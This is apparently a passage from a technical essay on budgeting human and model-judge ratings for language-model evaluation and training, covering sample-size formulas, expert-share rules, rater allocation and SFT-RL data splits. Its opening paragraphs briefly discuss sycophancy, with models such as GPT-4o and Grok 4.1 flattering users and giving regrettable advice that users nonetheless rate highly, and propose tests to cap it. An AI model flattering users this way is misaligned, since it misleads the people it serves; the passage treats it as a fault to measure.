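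The case for following users' preferences is weaker when those preferences depend on a belief that may be false. Someone who prefers an answer because it seems accurate has made a mistake by their own standard if the answer is wrong. So has someone who prefers advice because it feels supportive but later regrets the result. Users vote before they have checked the facts or seen the results, so their votes are only imperfect evidence of whether the answer was good. The votes also leave out other people the answer may affect, such as the partner or friend on the other side of an argument.

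A developer can sometimes tell these cases apart by asking users again later. If users still prefer the answer they chose after learning that it contained an error, or after acting on it, the developer has less reason to call their preference a mistake. If many change their minds, the original win rate was biased when measured against their later judgement. Asking again takes more work than counting clicks, but a developer could do it for a small random sample of conversations.

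Features that are purely a matter of taste need not affect the release decision much. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by planning several personalities for users to choose from, noting that one default can't suit everyone. If users can choose the tone, a developer doesn't have to impose the majority's taste on everyone else. But the personality a user chooses should not affect whether the answers are true.

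A developer can set separate limits for accuracy and sycophancy that a high win rate can't override. A rule that a new version must not be clearly more sycophantic than the old one would have blocked Grok 4.1's release until xAI brought the rate down. Such a test can be cheap, because a few hundred questions are enough to detect a rise from 7% to 19%, and the developer doesn't have to pay raters to judge replies to questions with known answers, such as the sodium bicarbonate question.

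A single test would still miss a great deal, because a model could correct every false claim about chemistry and still tell an angry user to send an email they will regret. GPT-4o's worst behaviour was bad advice of this kind, and judging it requires people or models that are not being flattered.

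## How to divide a fixed rating budget

A developer can detect a tripling in sycophancy with a few hundred questions, but many release decisions depend on much smaller differences. Distinguishing a 52% win rate for a new version from an even split takes thousands of ratings. Few developers can afford that many from experts, so they have to decide which items experts should rate and leave the rest to a cheaper rater.

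### Ratings needed to detect a small difference

For a win rate near 50%, the standard formula for the number of independent ratings is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / difference²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists (80% power). The 0.25 is the variance of a yes/no rating. For a difference of 2 percentage points, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900 ratings.

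| True win rate | Ratings needed | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | $1,960 | $20 |
| 55% | 784 | $7,840 | $78 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $49,000 | $490 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $196,000 | $1,960 |

Detecting a difference half as large costs four times as much. A bias of 2 percentage points among the cheap raters in the last column would be indistinguishable from a true win rate of 52%.

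### The best share for experts

Prediction-powered inference removes a judge's bias with a trusted sample, but the developer still has to choose the size of that sample. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best choice for a fixed budget. The cheap rater rates every item, and the expensive one rates a random share of them:

expert share = √(price ratio × error / (variance − error))

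The price ratio is the cheap rater's price divided by the expert's. The error is the average squared difference between their ratings. For yes/no ratings, this is the share of items on which they disagree. The variance is that of the experts' ratings.

The judge in the earlier 200-answer example disagreed with the experts on 14% of answers, and the experts' ratings had a variance of 0.236. If the judge costs a hundredth as much as an expert, experts should rate √(0.01 × 0.14 / 0.096), or about 12%, of the items. Compared with spending the same money on experts alone, the variance of the estimate is:

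(0.12 + 0.01) × (0.096 + 0.14/0.12) / 0.236 = 0.70

The variance therefore falls by about 30%. With $1,000 and experts at $10 a rating, the developer could buy 100 expert ratings and get a typical error of 4.9 points. Under the rule, the developer buys 92 expert ratings and spends the remaining $76 or so on 765 judge ratings. The typical error falls to 4.1 points. Reaching that error with experts alone would cost about $1,440.

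The exact share of items sent to experts matters little unless it is very small. Compared with using experts alone, sending them 5% of items would still reduce the variance by 26%, and sending 25% would reduce it by 28%. But sending only 1% would increase the variance by 19%, because so few expert ratings give an imprecise estimate of the judge's bias.

The judge's accuracy matters much more, as the next table shows for the same prices and variance.

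| Judge disagrees with experts on | Share of items for experts | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of items | 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 14% | 12% | 30% |
| 20% | 24% | 8% |
| 23.4% or more | 100% | None |

In the last row, the developer should ignore the judge. A judge is worth using under this rule only if its error is below the variance of the expert ratings multiplied by expert price / (expert price + judge price), which is 0.236/1.01 here. If the judge that disagrees on 14% of items cost a tenth as much as an expert instead of a hundredth, using it would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 6%.

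A developer can check a split after the fact by comparing the share of the variance that comes from correcting the judge with the share of the spending that goes to experts. At the best split, the two shares are equal. In the example, both are 92%. If the variance share is much larger, the developer should buy more expert ratings.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) derives a similar square-root rule, and its main experiment illustrates this check. The experiment compared five versions of a system on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, using a cheap judge and treating GPT-5's ratings, which cost 16 times as much, as the truth. With GPT-5 ratings for only 5% of items, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly at a fourteenth of the full cost. But uncertainty about the correction made up about 90% of the variance, while GPT-5 accounted for only 44% of the spending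 on any one version, so the square-root rule would have GPT-5 rate about 17% of items instead.

The smaller share was enough to rank the five versions, partly because one was deliberately unhelpful and so easy to tell from the others. A developer who needs a precise score would want the larger share.

### Sending harder items to experts

A random sample wastes some expert time on items that the judge almost always gets right. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the chance of sending an item to an expert should instead be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. If that error is above a threshold, an expert should always rate the item.

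Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the judge is wrong on 4% of the easy ones and 24% of the hard ones. Its average error rate is still 14%. At the same prices, experts should rate about 6% of the easy items and 16% of the hard ones, which reduces the variance by 40% instead of 30%.

The developer must then weight the corrections so that the hard items don't count too much. Each easy item that an expert checks represents about 15 easy items, and each hard item represents about six. The estimate is unbiased even if the developer misjudges which items are hard, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

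Misjudging difficulty makes the estimate less precise. If the judge were equally accurate on both kinds of item, these sampling rates would reduce the variance by only 17%, less than a plain random sample would. If the developer had the two kinds the wrong way round, the variance would be 7% higher than with experts alone. The greatest danger is a judge that is confidently wrong, because experts rarely check the items it is confident about and each mistake they find there carries a large weight.

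Similar reasoning applies when a developer runs a model judge several times per item and averages the scores. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) shows that giving every item the same number of runs is wasteful when scores vary more on some items than on others. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on half the items and 3 points on the rest. Running the judge twice on each item in the first half and six times on each of the others gives average scores with a mean variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for four runs on every item.

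*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to several judges with different prices, since a small specialized judge may be more reliable in its field than an expensive general one. The developer doesn't know the variances in advance, so the method estimates them as it spends the budget.

### Results on real ratings

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules on several existing datasets. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's on Chatbot Arena prompts. The expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rating came from a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict those verdicts. The researchers set the sampling rates using comparisons between other models.

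The rule that favours hard items reached a typical error of 5 points at about 40% of the cost of using the expensive rater alone. On a version of the data with only the easiest and hardest quarters of the items, the figure was about 50%. The rule's advantage over random sampling was greater on that version, as the theory predicts, but the researchers had chosen the items to make difficulty vary.

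The best sampling rates depend on the judge's errors, which a developer with no earlier comparisons hasn't measured yet. The researchers had the expensive rater rate the first 200 items and estimated the judge's errors from those. They still found savings on later items, but smaller ones. At $10 a rating, the first 200 would cost $2,000, twice the whole budget in the example above. Those ratings also count towards the final estimate, but a developer with a small budget would have no money left to apply the error estimates to later items.

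Favouring hard items helped less when the expensive raters were people. In one dataset, people rated whether answers were correct and supported by a source. The judge was fairly good on average there, but its estimated uncertainty varied little between items, so favouring hard items did only slightly better than random sampling. On a set of summaries in several languages, the judge was too weak for either approach to save much. Perfect knowledge of the judge's errors would have improved the results considerably on several datasets, so better estimates of a judge's uncertainty could be valuable.

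For a first test, random sampling seems the safer choice, and it also needs less precise information. With 200 ratings, a developer might estimate the judge's 14% error rate as anywhere from about 9% to 19%. A share based on either figure would still reduce the variance by at least 29%.

### Planning the number of human reviews

A developer may instead start from the precision a decision requires and ask how few expert ratings will provide it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a two-stage study. In the first stage a judge rates all N items, and in the second experts rate a random sample of them. Rearranging the earlier formula for the effective number of expert ratings gives the number to buy, where the target is how many the study would need with experts alone:

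expert ratings = target × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × target/N)

ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. In Kim's example, the target is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, 65 expert ratings are enough. More judge ratings could reduce that number by at most five, because it cannot fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60.

Without a judge, detecting a 52% win rate takes 4,900 expert ratings and costs $49,000. If ρ² is 0.49, as in the 200-answer example, and the judge still costs a hundredth as much as an expert, the cheapest plan under Kim's formula is about 2,740 expert ratings and 26,900 judge ratings, for about $30,100. The saving is 39% rather than the 30% above because the formula assumes that the developer gives the judge's ratings the best possible weight.

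Kim also considers two groups of 500 items, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 expert ratings, the best plan is to have experts rate 94 items, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. Across Kim's examples, separate rates saved at most 12.9% of the expert ratings, and barely 2% when the two groups were more alike. Separate rates are worth using when the items already fall into groups, such as subjects or languages, but the savings are too small to make a far too expensive study affordable.

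The plan depends on a value of ρ² that usually comes from a small pilot study. If the developer expects 0.70 and buys 65 expert ratings with 2,000 judge ratings, but the true value is 0.50, the result will be about as precise as 126 expert ratings instead of the planned 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value. The method also assumes one expert per item.

### More items or more raters per item

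Developers who pay people to rate each item must also choose between rating more items and getting more opinions on each. For a simple average such as a win rate, the variance is:

variance between items / N + variance between raters / (N × K)

N is the number of items and K is the number of raters per item. The budget fixes N × K, so the second term stays the same however the developer divides the ratings. The first term is smallest when N is as large as possible. If the variance is 0.05 between items and 0.20 between raters, 1,000 items with one rating each give a typical error of 1.6 points, while 100 items with ten ratings each give 2.6 points. One rating per item is therefore best for estimating an average, unless the items are expensive.

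But a developer may want to know more than the average. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how the best way to divide a budget depends on what is being measured. They used datasets with several ratings per item, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

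The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings in each dataset and used it to simulate new ratings. They also simulated two AI models that give several answers per item. Model A's answers follow the same pattern as people's, while some of model B's are random noise. They then checked which combinations of N and K could show that A was better, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item.

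The comparison covered several measures. Majority accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. Total variation measures how far the model's full distribution of answers is from people's, by adding up the differences in the share of each answer.

Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, while model A calls it toxic in 70% of its answers and model B in 62%. With one answer each, A matches a random person 58% of the time and B about 55%, a small difference that would show up over many items. With hundreds of answers each, the majority answer for both models is "toxic", so both are correct and A's lead disappears. Total variation shows the opposite pattern. With hundreds of answers each, A's distance from people is close to 0 and B's is close to 0.16.

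The table gives the smallest budget that separated the models when 30% of B's answers were noise, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset | Majority accuracy: ratings | Raters per item | Total variation: ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

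There were exceptions. For a question about job-related tweets with 12 possible answers, even majority accuracy worked best with 100 raters per item.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them to suit the measure. The advice on raters is sound for measuring the spread of opinion, but a developer shouldn't copy the exact figures. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per comment, a test covers only eight comments. That works in the simulation because the noise affects every item, but a real model may fail only on certain kinds of prompt, and eight comments could easily miss them all. The figure of 1,000 ratings also applies to a model with a lot of noise, not to comparing two versions that score a few points apart.

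The simulation also treated every rating as coming from a new person, but in practice one person rates many items and brings the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the analysis by resampling real raters. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for this raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 ratings to 2,500 for majority accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for several other measures.

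The effect was larger when the models were more alike. On the chatbot safety data, when 20% of B's answers were noise, even 50,000 ratings could not separate the models by majority accuracy once the researchers accounted for each rater's habits. An average measure of the spread of opinion needed 2,500 ratings to separate them. A developer should therefore record who gave each rating and, where possible, hire more people to rate fewer items each. This makes recruitment and training more expensive, but it brings the ratings closer to the independence that the sample-size formula assumes.

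### Example answers or preference ratings

A training budget has to cover both example answers and the ratings that guide reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on up to 15,000 examples. For mathematics, following instructions, summarizing and general helpfulness, they tried spending 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget on example answers.

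The researchers found that a wide range of splits between example answers and preference pairs worked well. For most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range gave results within 10% of the best. The range of good splits was generally wider for larger models. It also widened when example answers cost up to ten times as much as preference pairs. In those tests, the researchers left out buying no example answers because it consistently did worse.

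A 10% tolerance is generous, however. If the best split gives 90% accuracy, a split that gives 81% counts as good enough, and few developers would accept that loss.

Wang and colleagues suggest finding a good split with the smallest model in a family. The developer trains it with each of the five splits, keeps the splits whose results are within 5% or 10% of the best, and uses the middle of that range for the large model. In their tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split met the 5% tolerance 94.3% of the time and the 10% tolerance 97.1% of the time. The tolerance is easier to meet when the range of acceptable splits is wide, so always dividing the money evenly might also have done well.

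Testing a split of 100% takes a full budget of example answers, and testing 0% takes a full budget of preference pairs. A developer who has neither would have to buy twice as much data as the final training run needs. The procedure makes more sense for a developer who can use existing data for the small model, or who expects to train many models on the same task. The results are less certain for general-purpose training, because each experiment used data that closely matched its test.

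When the data must come from specialists, the developer also has to choose whom to pay. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (Wu, Moraffah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches medical questions to experts according to their knowledge and price. It might pay one researcher $7 to answer a question about mRNA vaccines and another $4 to answer one about a cancer treatment. The system estimates what each expert knows from their publications and learns to choose the questions that improve the model most per dollar, without asking for the same knowledge twice. In the simulations, an expert's price depended on the impact factors of the journals they had published in. A developer would need to use real fees, since a well-published expert may charge more without giving better answers to routine questions.
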